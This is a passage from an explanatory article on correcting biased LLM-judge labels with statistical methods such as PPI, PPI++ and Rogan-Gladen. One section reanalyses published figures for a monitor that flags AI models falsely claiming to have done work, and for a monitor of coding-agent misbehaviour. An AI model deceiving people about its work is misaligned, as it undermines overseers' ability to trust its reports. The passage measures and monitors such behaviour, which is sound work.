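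Position bias also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5's choices deviated only 4 points from an even split between positions on MT-Bench. But when the same model compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it changed its preference on 908 pairs when the order changed, and in 794 of them it chose the second summary both times. With long texts, GPT-5.2 reversed its preference on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026).

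A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when Norman and colleagues repeated their prompts, but it had the largest position bias of all their judges. Asking in both orders and averaging the results cancels a pure preference for one position, but it also turns every pair with conflicting verdicts into a tie. Awuni and colleagues found such conflicts in 55.4% of pairs with their older open-weight judges.

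Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge's own answers may actually be better. Awuni and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared one another's answers, and no model judged its own. Each family's answers received more support from its own judge than from the others, by 6.7 percentage points on average. A simpler comparison within each judge had made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. Familiarity may explain much of the preference. The judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this shrank the estimated effect by 61%.

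Earlier studies may have exaggerated how much models favour their own answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges preferred their own wrong or inferior answers to better ones. They then replaced each judge's answer with another model's similarly poor answer to the same question and asked again. The judges often preferred the replacement too, which suggests that they couldn't tell which answer was right. On average, this uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, particularly in larger models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 gave their own work higher raw scores than other models' work, while Grok 4.3 gave its own lower scores,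 but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

### Do different judges make the same mistakes?

Taking a majority vote among several judges works well if their errors are independent. Suppose the company used three judges, each with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.92. If their errors were independent, the majority would flag 6.2% of conversations, close to the true 5%. If all three made the same mistakes, the majority would still flag 11.6%.

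Models often make the same errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would have given 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%.

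One can express this overlap as a number of effective votes. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. However many judges one adds, the formula never exceeds 1/ρ, or 2.6 here. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though independence predicts less than one.

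Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which they disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the nine judges also provided only as much information as two independent votes on an ordinary preference task.

Newer judges from different companies also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent, so the second and third judges added little.

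Adding weaker judges can make a panel more diverse without making it more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open-weight ones and got 3.8 effective votes. The panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three strong judges. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

Counting every vote as a separate observation also makes intervals too narrow. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, this mistake made one system look significantly better when a test that counted each pair once found no significant difference.

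### When uncorrected labels are good enough

Naive estimates can still rank models correctly. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, the formula for p gives

p_B − p_A = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)(θ_B − θ_A).

The first factor is positive for any judge better than chance, so the order stays the same even though the gap shrinks. If the judge in the reversal example graded B the same way it grades A, B would score 78.75% and lead by 3.25 points instead of 5. Detecting a smaller gap takes more labels, but AI labels are cheap. The same reasoning applies to trends over time, if the kinds of conversation stay similar, and to groups of users, if the company knows each user's group rather than guessing it.

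Low error rates are tolerable even if they differ between models. Suppose a judge wrongly grades at most 2% of right answers and 2% of wrong answers, whichever model wrote them. Then, apart from chance variation, its grades cannot reverse a true accuracy gap of more than about 2 points between two models. A developer may not need any correction when one model is clearly better than the other.

Bias in AI labels matters more when models are close in quality. Awuni and colleagues note that the 6.7-point family preference they measured is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a ranking of models by an LLM judge. The median gap was about 1 point. In Fiedler's maths comparison, the two models were truly within 0.3 points of each other, but both judges put Qwen ahead by about 4 points, with intervals that excluded zero. This happened even though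 Fiedler had found no statistically significant difference in how well the judges graded the two models.

A developer needs human labels for answers from each model to tell whether the judge's errors are small or equal across models. The developer can also use those labels to correct the estimates.

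## How can a few trusted labels correct many AI labels?

Both people and the judge labelled the company's sample of 500 conversations, so the company can measure the judge's error. People found 25 harmful conversations, or 5% of the sample. The judge caught 20 of those and raised 38 false alarms. It therefore flagged 58 conversations, or 11.6%, which is 6.6 points too high. The judge also flagged 11.6% of the other 20,000 conversations. Subtracting 6.6 points leaves 5%, the true rate.

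Angelopoulos and colleagues named this method *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) in 2023. In symbols, the estimate is

(mean of F over the N items) + (mean of Y − F over the n items).

The estimate is unbiased for any judge. If E stands for the average over all traffic, then

average of the first term = E[F]

average of the second term = E[Y] − E[F]

and the sum is E[Y], which is θ. The proof assumes that both sets of conversations are random draws from the same traffic and that the judge did not learn from the trusted labels. It assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy. A judge that flagged conversations by flipping a coin would also give an unbiased estimate, though a very imprecise one.

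The two terms come from different conversations, so their variances add up to

Var(Y − F)/n + Var(F)/N.

For the company, Y − F is −1 for a false alarm, +1 for a miss and 0 when people and the judge agree. The variance of Y − F is 0.082 and that of F is 0.103, so the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.082/500 + 0.103/20,000), or 2.5 points. The 500 human labels alone gave a margin of 1.9 points, so adding the 20,000 AI labels with plain PPI made the estimate less precise.

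### Why plain PPI can lose to human labels alone

Harm is rare, so the variance of the human labels is only 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.048. The judge's errors vary more, because the judge disagrees with people on 43 of the 500 conversations, while only 25 of the 500 are harmful. The size of the judge's error is therefore harder to estimate than the rate of harm is to estimate directly.

The same judge would be useful if harm were common. If half of all conversations were harmful, the margin would be 4.4 points with human labels alone and 3.3 with PPI. Fewer false alarms would help too. If harm stayed at 5% but the judge's specificity rose from 0.92 to 0.99, the margin with PPI would be 1.3 points.

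*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example in which PPI works well. In the example, people would accept 73.3% of a question-answering system's answers. The 95% interval from 100 human labels runs from 65% to 82%. The interval from an AI judge's 5,000 labels is narrow, but it centres on 70% and misses the true rate. PPI combines both sets of labels to give an interval that contains the true rate and is much narrower than the one from human labels alone.

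### PPI++ gives the AI labels a weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, let the data decide how much the AI labels should count. Their estimate of a mean is

(mean of Y over n) + λ × (mean of F over N − mean of F over n).

With λ = 0 the estimate is the average of the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is plain PPI. The two means of F have the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ.

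Written this way, the method adjusts for an unlucky sample. Suppose that 30 of the 500 conversations, or 6%, were harmful, and that the judge flagged 13.2% of the 500 but only 11.6% of the other 20,000. The higher flag rate suggests that the sample contains too many harmful conversations, so the 6% estimate should come down. Plain PPI subtracts the full 1.6-point difference, which gives 4.4%, while PPI++ subtracts only part of it.

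To find the best λ, one can write out the variance of the estimate:

[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y,F) + λ²(1 + n/N) Var(F)] / n.

Cov(Y,F) is the *covariance*, which measures how much the human and AI labels rise and fall together. As a function of λ, the variance is a parabola with its lowest point at

λ = Cov(Y,F) / ((1 + n/N) Var(F)).

For the company, Cov(Y,F) is the share of conversations that are both harmful and flagged, minus the product of the harmful rate and the flagged rate, which is 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.116, or 0.034. This makes λ about 0.33. The margin of error falls to 1.7 points, slightly below the 1.9 points from human labels alone.

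For yes-or-no labels, the best λ is the chance that a flagged conversation is harmful minus the chance that an unflagged one is, apart from the small correction factor 1 + n/N. Here these chances are 34.5% and 1.1%, so a flag raises the probability of harm by about 33 percentage points. Plain PPI treats each additional flag as one additional harmful conversation, which is about three times too much. Because the parabola is symmetric, plain PPI (λ = 1) beats human labels alone (λ = 0) only when the best λ is above 0.5.

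Handling flagged and unflagged conversations separately gives the same result without λ. People found harm in 20 of the 58 flagged conversations and 5 of the 442 others. The judge flagged 11.6% of the large set, so the estimate is 0.116 × 20/58 + 0.884 × 5/442, or 5%, again with a margin of 1.7 points. Hofer and colleagues proposed such estimates for judges that return a few fixed labels, and found them substantially better than plain PPI.

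If the AI labels were useless, λ would be close to zero and PPI++ would rely almost entirely on the human labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated AI labels by adding different amounts of noise to the true values. With little noise, PPI++ performed like plain PPI, and with a lot of noise it performed like human labels alone. With moderate noise, it clearly beat both. Analysts have to estimate λ from the data, so the guarantee that PPI++ does at least as well as human labels alone holds only for large samples.

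### Working backwards from the judge's error rates

If the company knows how often the judge misses harm and how often it raises false alarms, it can also work out which true rate would produce the observed flag rate p. Solving the earlier formula for p gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For the company, the correction gives (0.116 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.036 / 0.72 = 5%.

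But the company has to estimate the two error rates. Its random sample of 500 contains only 25 harmful conversations, so its estimate of the sensitivity is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.96. Across that range, the corrected rate of harm would vary from 6.4% down to 4.1%. The 475 harmless conversations give a much narrower interval for the specificity, from 0.896 to 0.944, but the corrected rate would vary more across it, from 1.7% to 8.1%. This is because nearly all the traffic is harmless, so a small change in the false-alarm rate affects many conversations. The overall margin of error is 3.5 percentage points. If harm were common, uncertainty about the sensitivity would matter more.

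Fiedler shows that when all the trusted labels come from one random sample, the Rogan-Gladen estimate equals the PPI++ estimate with λ = 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1). For the company, this λ is 1.39, more than four times the best value.

| Method | λ | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 5% | 1.9 points |
| PPI++ | 0.33 | 5% | 1.7 points |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 5% | 2.5 points |
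| Rogan-Gladen | 1.39 | 5% | 3.5 points |

As a judge gets worse and its sensitivity plus specificity approaches 1, PPI++ gives its labels almost no weight, but the Rogan-Gladen weight grows without limit. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than Rogan-Gladen, especially with poor judges.

Lee and colleagues' confidence intervals account for uncertainty in both the flag rate and the judge's error rates. To make the intervals more reliable in small samples, they add one imaginary correct label and one imaginary wrong label when estimating sensitivity, and again when estimating specificity. They tested the intervals in simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 AI labels and 200 trusted ones, running 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates. The naive intervals almost never contained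 the true rate, except at a few rates where the judge's errors nearly cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every rate.

They then estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its opponents on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of responses. GPT-4.1-mini judged the responses, and a random tenth of the human votes served as trusted labels. The naive estimates were biased for all six chatbots. The correction removed most of the bias, and its intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of repetitions. The intervals were wide, though, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

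Using the same number of human labels directly would have given a more precise estimate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on this benchmark, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula implies that both must exceed about 85% when the true rate is 50%, the most favourable case. At the company's true rate of 5%, both must exceed about 96%. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

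### When old labels meet new traffic

Rogan-Gladen can still be the better choice if the trusted labels come from a different period or source. Suppose that harm doubles to 10% next month, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge now flags 15.2% of conversations. If the company reuses its 500 old labels, the corrections give very different answers:

| Method | Estimate when 10% are harmful |
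|---|---|
| Old human labels only | 5.0% |
| PPI++ | 6.2% |
| Plain PPI | 8.6% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 10.0% |

Plain PPI subtracts the same 6.6 points as before, but the judge's net error has shrunk to 5.2 points because there are more harmful conversations to miss and fewer harmless ones to flag. PPI++ stays close to the human labels, which are now out of date. Rogan-Gladen uses only the judge's error rates on harmful and on harmless conversations, and these haven't changed. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that held the true rate at 50% and varied the rate among the trusted labels from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased.

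The original PPI paper uses the same idea to count plankton. An underwater instrument photographed particles, and a model classified each one as plankton or detritus. Because the share of plankton changed between 2013 and 2014, Angelopoulos and colleagues used labelled images from 2013 to estimate how often the model confused the two classes. They then inverted those error rates to correct the model's plankton count for 329,832 images from 2014. The corrected confidence interval contained the true count, unlike the interval computed from the uncorrected labels.

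This approach fails if the judge's error rates change too. If users discover a kind of harmful request that the judge rarely recognizes, the judge's sensitivity falls, and correcting its labels with the old human labels underestimates the rate of harm.

### Can two models share one set of trusted labels?

A developer comparing models may also want to reuse the judge's error rates. The developer could have people label one model's answers, estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from those labels, and use those estimates to correct every other model's scores. For two models, this halves the number of human labels needed.

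With shared error rates, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the difference between two models is

(difference in the judge's scores) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The denominator is less than 1, so the correction always magnifies the judge's difference without changing its sign. In the earlier example of a reversal, model B was 5 points better than model A, but the judge scored A at 75.5% and B at 72.5%. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on A's answers gives the true 70% for A but only 65.4% for B, so A's false lead grows from 3 points to 4.6. Using the judge's error rates on B's answers to correct B's score would have given the correct 75%.

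Fiedler found this in real data. The table shows the estimated accuracy of Gemma 3 minus that of Qwen 2.5, in percentage points, with Mistral Large and Gemma 4 as judges.

| | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
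| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

With shared labels, the correction made every estimate worse, and all four intervals excluded the true value. Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but it made the Rogan-Gladen intervals in biology too wide to be useful. One ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate labels worked well in maths. In biology, its estimates had the right direction but overstated the difference, and three of the four intervals excluded the true value. These four estimates, from two labelled sample sizes for each judge, compare the same two models on the same subject, so they are not independent tests of PPI++.

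A developer can check whether models can reasonably share labels by comparing the judge's sensitivity plus specificity across them. In biology, this check clearly showed a problem with sharing. In maths, the difference was not statistically significant, yet sharing labels still raised the error from 4.9 to 9.2 points with Mistral Large and from 4.1 to 6.0 points with Gemma 4. A non-significant difference is not enough to justify sharing, especially when the models are close. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when those rates look bad.

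In Fiedler's simulations, sharing one correction between two models could be worse than no correction. When the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.3 for one model and reached 0.6 for the other, the shared correction had more bias and lower coverage than the judge's raw scores. PPI++ with separate labels for each model remained reliable.

### Redoing a laboratory's arithmetic

Developers sometimes publish enough numbers for outsiders to attempt a correction. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI describes an AI monitor that read models' written reasoning for signs of deception, such as claiming to have done something they hadn't. In a large set of conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking. On an internal test set, OpenAI estimated that the monitor had a *recall* (another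 name for sensitivity) of 84% and a *precision* (the share of flags that are correct) of 81%.

If these figures hold in real traffic, the true rate is the flag rate × precision / recall. That gives 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking, close to the raw flag rates because false alarms and misses nearly cancel.

However, precision depends on how common deception is. The judge in the running example has a precision of 34% when 5% of conversations are harmful, but would have one of 91% if half were. OpenAI doesn't say what share of its test set was deceptive. If it was half, the published figures imply that the monitor flagged 20% of the honest conversations. In real traffic it would then have flagged at least a fifth of all responses, and it flagged far fewer. The false-alarm rate in real traffic must therefore be about 2% or lower, assuming it is the same for both models. Within that limit,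 the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a wide range of answers:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

o3 deceives more often than the newer model in every row, so OpenAI's conclusion that the newer model improved holds if the monitor makes the same errors on both. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because o3 deceived between 2 and 28 times as often, depending on the false-alarm rate. OpenAI could narrow this range by having people label a random sample of real responses, including ones the monitor did not flag.

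The monitor's errors may also differ between models. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI warns that removing identifying details from conversations may have led the monitor to wrongly flag responses for fabricated facts, and that these errors may have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking differently.

The same card shows how hard it is to measure sensitivity for rare behaviour. OpenAI reports that a monitor for coding agents caught 97.6% of serious misbehaviour in real internal transcripts. OpenAI had only 21 such transcripts and ran the monitor ten times on each. Repeated runs on one transcript are weak evidence of how the monitor would handle others. Even if it had caught all 21 every time, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would extend down to about 84%. In OpenAI's tests, the monitor classified only 0.01% of cases as this serious. At that rate, a random sample would need about 210,000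 transcripts to include 21.

### From averages to regressions

Analysts often want more than an average. The company might ask whether long conversations are harmful more often than short ones. Suppose half are long and 5% of each kind are harmful, but the judge flags 8.6% of short conversations and 14.6% of long ones. A regression on the AI labels would show a difference of 6 percentage points that doesn't exist. In the trusted sample, the judge's rate is too high by 3.6 points for short conversations and 9.6 for long ones, and subtracting these errors removes the false difference.

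PPI extends this idea to any quantity found by minimizing a *loss*, a measure of how badly a model fits the data. At the minimum, the slope of the average loss, called the *gradient*, is zero. For example, the mean minimizes the average of ½(y − θ)². The gradient for each item is θ − y, so the average gradient is zero when θ equals the average of y.

AI labels give a biased gradient, so the minimum ends up in the wrong place. For a candidate value of θ, PPI corrects the gradient as follows:

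1. Compute the average gradient over the large set, using F.
2. In the trusted set, compute the average gradient with Y minus the average gradient with F.
3. Add the two results. The estimate is the value of θ that makes the sum zero.

For a mean, this reduces to the formula at the start of the section. For a linear or logistic regression on an explanatory variable x, the correction in step 2 is the average of x(F − Y), so it picks up errors that become more common as x rises. The method assumes the analyst has the true x for every item, which holds for conversation length but not for a guessed age.

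The original method for logistic regression tests every candidate value on a grid and keeps those for which the corrected gradient could plausibly be zero. This is impractical with more than two or three coefficients. PPI++ instead minimizes a corrected loss directly:

(average loss with Y over n) + λ × (average loss with F over N − average loss with F over n).

It then computes a confidence interval for the result. The method works for models with many coefficients, and λ again reduces the influence of poor AI labels.

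Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the original PPI on several scientific datasets with known true labels. They hid most of the labels and checked how many they needed to confirm a known result. In one test, they examined whether cells chemically modify proteins more often in regions without a fixed structure. AlphaFold, an AI model of protein structure, predicted which regions these were. The naive analysis greatly overstated the association. PPI needed 316 trusted labels to establish that the association existed, while an analysis using only trusted labels needed 799.

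In another test, a computer vision model classified galaxy images that volunteers had already labelled. PPI needed 189 human labels instead of 449 to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms. The reduction was smaller in a logistic regression of private health insurance on income, where PPI needed 5,569 labels instead of 6,653.

### Older versions of the same idea

Statisticians used these corrections long before LLM judges existed. Plain PPI for a mean is the *difference estimator* from survey sampling, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a survey might ask a few households about their income when tax records give a rough figure for every household. The estimator takes the average from the records for all households, then adds the average of survey answer minus record for the households surveyed.

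Survey statisticians also noticed that a full adjustment can be too large. The *regression estimator* multiplies the adjustment by the slope from a regression of the survey answers on the records. That slope is Cov(Y,F)/Var(F), the PPI++ weight without the factor 1 + n/N. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published results on generalized versions of both estimators in 1976.

Researchers in causal inference face a similar problem because they never see how a patient would have fared under the treatment the patient didn't receive. *Augmented inverse-probability weighting* (AIPW), which Robins and Rotnitzky developed in the 1990s, treats these unseen outcomes as missing labels. The method starts with a prediction F for every item. If an item has a trusted label Y, the method adds (Y − F)/π, where π is the chance that the item would receive one. An item with a 1 in 41 chance, like those in the company's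 sample, represents 41 items, so its error counts 41 times. The estimate is the average of the resulting values over all n + N items. Because π can differ between items, the method also works when some are more likely to receive a human label than others.

When every item is equally likely to get a human label, *PPI++* shows that AIPW gives the same estimate as PPI++ with λ = 1/(1 + n/N). For the company, λ would be 0.98, so using the judge's raw flags as predictions would give nearly the same poor margin as plain PPI. But AIPW is meant to use the estimated chance of harm as its prediction, which is 0.345 for a flag and 0.011 for a pass. If the company uses these values, the margin falls to 1.7 points, the same as with PPI++.

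PPI added simple procedures that use any model's predictions to estimate medians and regression coefficients as well as averages, without assumptions about how the model works. Hofer and colleagues note that few machine learning researchers knew of the difference estimator until recently.

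## How many human labels can AI labels replace?

With PPI++, the company's 20,000 AI labels reduced its margin of error from 1.9 points to 1.7. Having people label about 150 more conversations would have done the same.

To calculate this, put the best λ into the variance formula for PPI++, which gives

Var(Y)/n × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the human and AI labels, Cov(Y,F) / √(Var(Y) × Var(F)). It is 0 if the AI labels are unrelated to the human ones and 1 if they match perfectly. When N is very large, n/N is close to zero and the variance becomes Var(Y)(1 − ρ²)/n. The average of m human labels has a variance of Var(Y)/m, so the two methods are equally precise when

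m = n / (1 − ρ²).

Each human label is then worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, a number we can call the *savings factor*. For a given margin of error, AI labels reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction ρ².

| Correlation ρ | Savings factor | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 0.50 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 0.71 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 81% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 90% |

The company's judge produces labels that have a correlation of 0.49 with human labels, so the savings factor is about 1.3. More AI labels would hardly raise the factor, which is 1.28 with 5,000 AI labels, 1.31 with 20,000 and 1.32 with an unlimited number.

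The saving may not cover the cost of the AI labels. At the 2023 prices quoted earlier ($0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI label), the company would spend about $1,230 on AI labels to save about $100 of human labelling. To break even, an AI label would have to cost about half a cent. A company that already runs the judge on all its traffic gets these labels at no extra cost.

How often a judge agrees with people is a poor guide to how many human labels it saves. The company's judge agrees with people 91.4% of the time, but its savings factor is only 1.3. If half of all conversations were harmful, the same judge would agree with people only 86% of the time, but its savings factor would be 2.1. A judge that flagged a random 5% of the company's conversations would agree with people 90.5% of the time and get the overall rate of harm right on average, but it would save no human labels.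 The company wouldn't know that this judge was unbiased, and checking would take as many human labels as measuring the rate of harm directly.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can be this useless at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%. They also showed that, for yes-or-no labels on random samples, no unbiased method is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ unless it also uses the content of the items, so no other unbiased correction of the same labels can beat 1/(1 − ρ²).

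### The limit of two

Developers often want to evaluate a new model that may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues' main theorem is about this case: if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels by more than half. The theorem assumes that:

- every answer is either right or wrong, and the judge either accepts or rejects it
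- people label a random sample of the answers
- the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are.

The last assumption compares answering a question with judging an answer. These are equally hard if each question has two options and the judge grades by comparing the answer with its own, because its verdict is then correct exactly when its own answer is. With more options, judging is easier, because a judge whose own answer is wrong can still correctly reject a different wrong answer.

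The following argument simplifies one of their proofs. Let b be the share of the model's answers that are right, so the variance of the true labels is b(1 − b).

1. Split the answers into those the judge accepts and those it rejects. If a share c of a group is right, the variance within that group is c(1 − c). Averaged over both groups, this is the variance that the judge's verdicts leave unexplained, and dividing it by b(1 − b) gives 1 − ρ².
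2. Now suppose someone has to guess whether each answer is right, knowing only the verdict. Calling every answer right would be wrong a share 1 − b of the time. Following the judge would be wrong at least as often, because the judge is no more accurate than the model. Calling every answer wrong, or doing the opposite of what the judge suggests, is no better. Every strategy is therefore wrong at least 1 − b of the time.
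3. Within a group, the best guess is wrong for a share c or 1 − c of the answers, whichever is smaller. The variance c(1 − c) is always at least half of that share. The unexplained variance is therefore at least (1 − b)/2.
4. Dividing by b(1 − b) shows that 1 − ρ² is at least 1/(2b). The savings factor is therefore at most 2b, which is less than 2 for any model that makes mistakes.

For example, suppose a model and a judge are each right 90% of the time. At best, the judge rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones. A rejected answer is then as likely to be right as wrong, so people still have to check, and the savings factor is 1.8.

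The limit also applies to the company. Its chatbot is harmless in 95% of conversations, but the judge is correct in only 91.4%, so no judge with that accuracy could have produced a factor above 1.9. Safer chatbots are harder to evaluate this way. If only 1% of conversations were harmful, the same judge would have a factor of 1.07, and a judge would have to be correct more than 99% of the time for the factor to exceed 2.

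Savings are smaller still when the judge and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose that, on questions with two options, the new model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge then accepts all of the model's wrong answers, because it would have given the same ones. Dorner and colleagues show that the savings factor in this case is at most 1.125.

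They also calculated savings factors for real models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, they used one model's answers as the answer key for another's. The factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models from 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbot responses, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model they tried judged the weakest. Earlier studies of PPI in model evaluation had found similar results. According to Dorner and colleagues, the gain was rarely worth more than 50% extra human labels and always less than 100%.

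### When AI labels can save more

If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit rises. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes ε times as many errors as the model, its savings factor is at most 2/ε. A judge with half as many errors could save up to three quarters of the human labels. Actual savings can be much lower. If the company's judge had a specificity of 0.99, it would make about 0.4 times as many errors as the chatbot. The limit would then be about 5, but the savings factor would be only 2.7.

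A judge can be more accurate than a strong model if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if developers have enough data to train a specialized judge. Developers still need to evaluate small, cheap models, which a stronger model can judge.

The theorem's limit usually doesn't apply to comparisons between closely matched models either. In these comparisons, a model's "accuracy" is its win rate, which is near 50%, and almost any useful judge is correct more often than that. If its errors favour neither side, a judge that agrees with people on 85% of pairs, as GPT-4 roughly did on MT-Bench, gives a factor of 1.96. The 2026 judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were right on about 92% of pairs, which would give a factor of 3.4.

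A judge can also output a probability instead of a verdict. Dorner and colleagues saved more labels when they used the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to other models' MMLU answers. The savings factor slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for the strongest models. They proved a similar limit for probabilities, but only when PPI++ is the correction method.

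The theorem doesn't cover trusted labels that are scores, such as ratings from 1 to 100. The formula 1/(1 − ρ²) still gives the savings from PPI++, because its derivation didn't assume yes-or-no labels, but the argument for a limit of 2 no longer works. The theorem also assumes that the items people label are chosen at random, and choosing them more carefully can further reduce the number of labels needed.

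### Does PPI++ ever do worse than human labels alone?

According to the paper that introduced PPI++, the method's confidence intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". That guarantee holds only for large samples because analysts have to estimate λ, but people are most tempted to use AI labels when they have few human labels.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out the exact variance for any number of human labels, assuming that AI labels are unlimited. In a small sample, even AI labels that are pure noise will correlate slightly with the human labels by chance. The estimated λ is then a little above or below 0, and the AI labels make the estimate less precise. For labels with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the variance is

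Var(Y)/n × [1 + (1 − (n − 2)ρ²) / (n − 1)].

PPI++ has lower variance than human labels alone only if the correlation between AI and human labels is stronger than 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.2 with 27 human labels and 0.1 with 102. Even if the AI labels are useless, the variance rises by only about 4% at n = 27 and 1% at n = 102.

Overconfidence is a more serious problem. The usual confidence interval treats λ as fixed, even though the analyst chose it to minimize the estimated variance in the same sample. Mani and colleagues show that the resulting interval is narrower than the one from human labels alone even when the AI labels are noise.

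*Cross-fitting* avoids this. The analyst splits the human labels into two halves, estimates λ on each half, uses each λ to correct the estimate from the other half, and averages the two results. This makes the estimate exactly unbiased, but each λ comes from half as many labels. The Gaussian threshold therefore rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.2 with 54 human labels and 0.1 with 204.

Mani and colleagues tested both versions on the protein and galaxy data from the original PPI research, drawing 50,000 samples at each size. AlphaFold's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true protein labels. Under the Gaussian formula, 4 labels would be enough for an improvement, or 8 with cross-fitting, but PPI++ needed about 10, or 20 with cross-fitting. For galaxies it needed 6, or 12 with cross-fitting. With 20 protein labels, the intervals without cross-fitting contained the true value 87%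 of the time instead of 95%. Cross-fitting improved coverage but tended to make the estimates slightly less accurate.

Rare outcomes need larger samples. With cross-fitting, the company's judge would start to help at about 13 human labels according to the Gaussian formula, but at about 60 according to Mani and colleagues' exact formula, which works for any distribution. The second figure is higher because even a sample of 60 would contain only about three harmful conversations. With 500 labels, estimating λ reduces the savings factor only from 1.32 to 1.27.

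An analyst can do this calculation before collecting labels, but must make an assumption about how good the judge is. In Mani and colleagues' example with yes-or-no labels, the best method at n = 20 depended on the judge's accuracy, while at n = 50 PPI++ was best across the whole range of accuracy they considered plausible.

### Savings in machine translation

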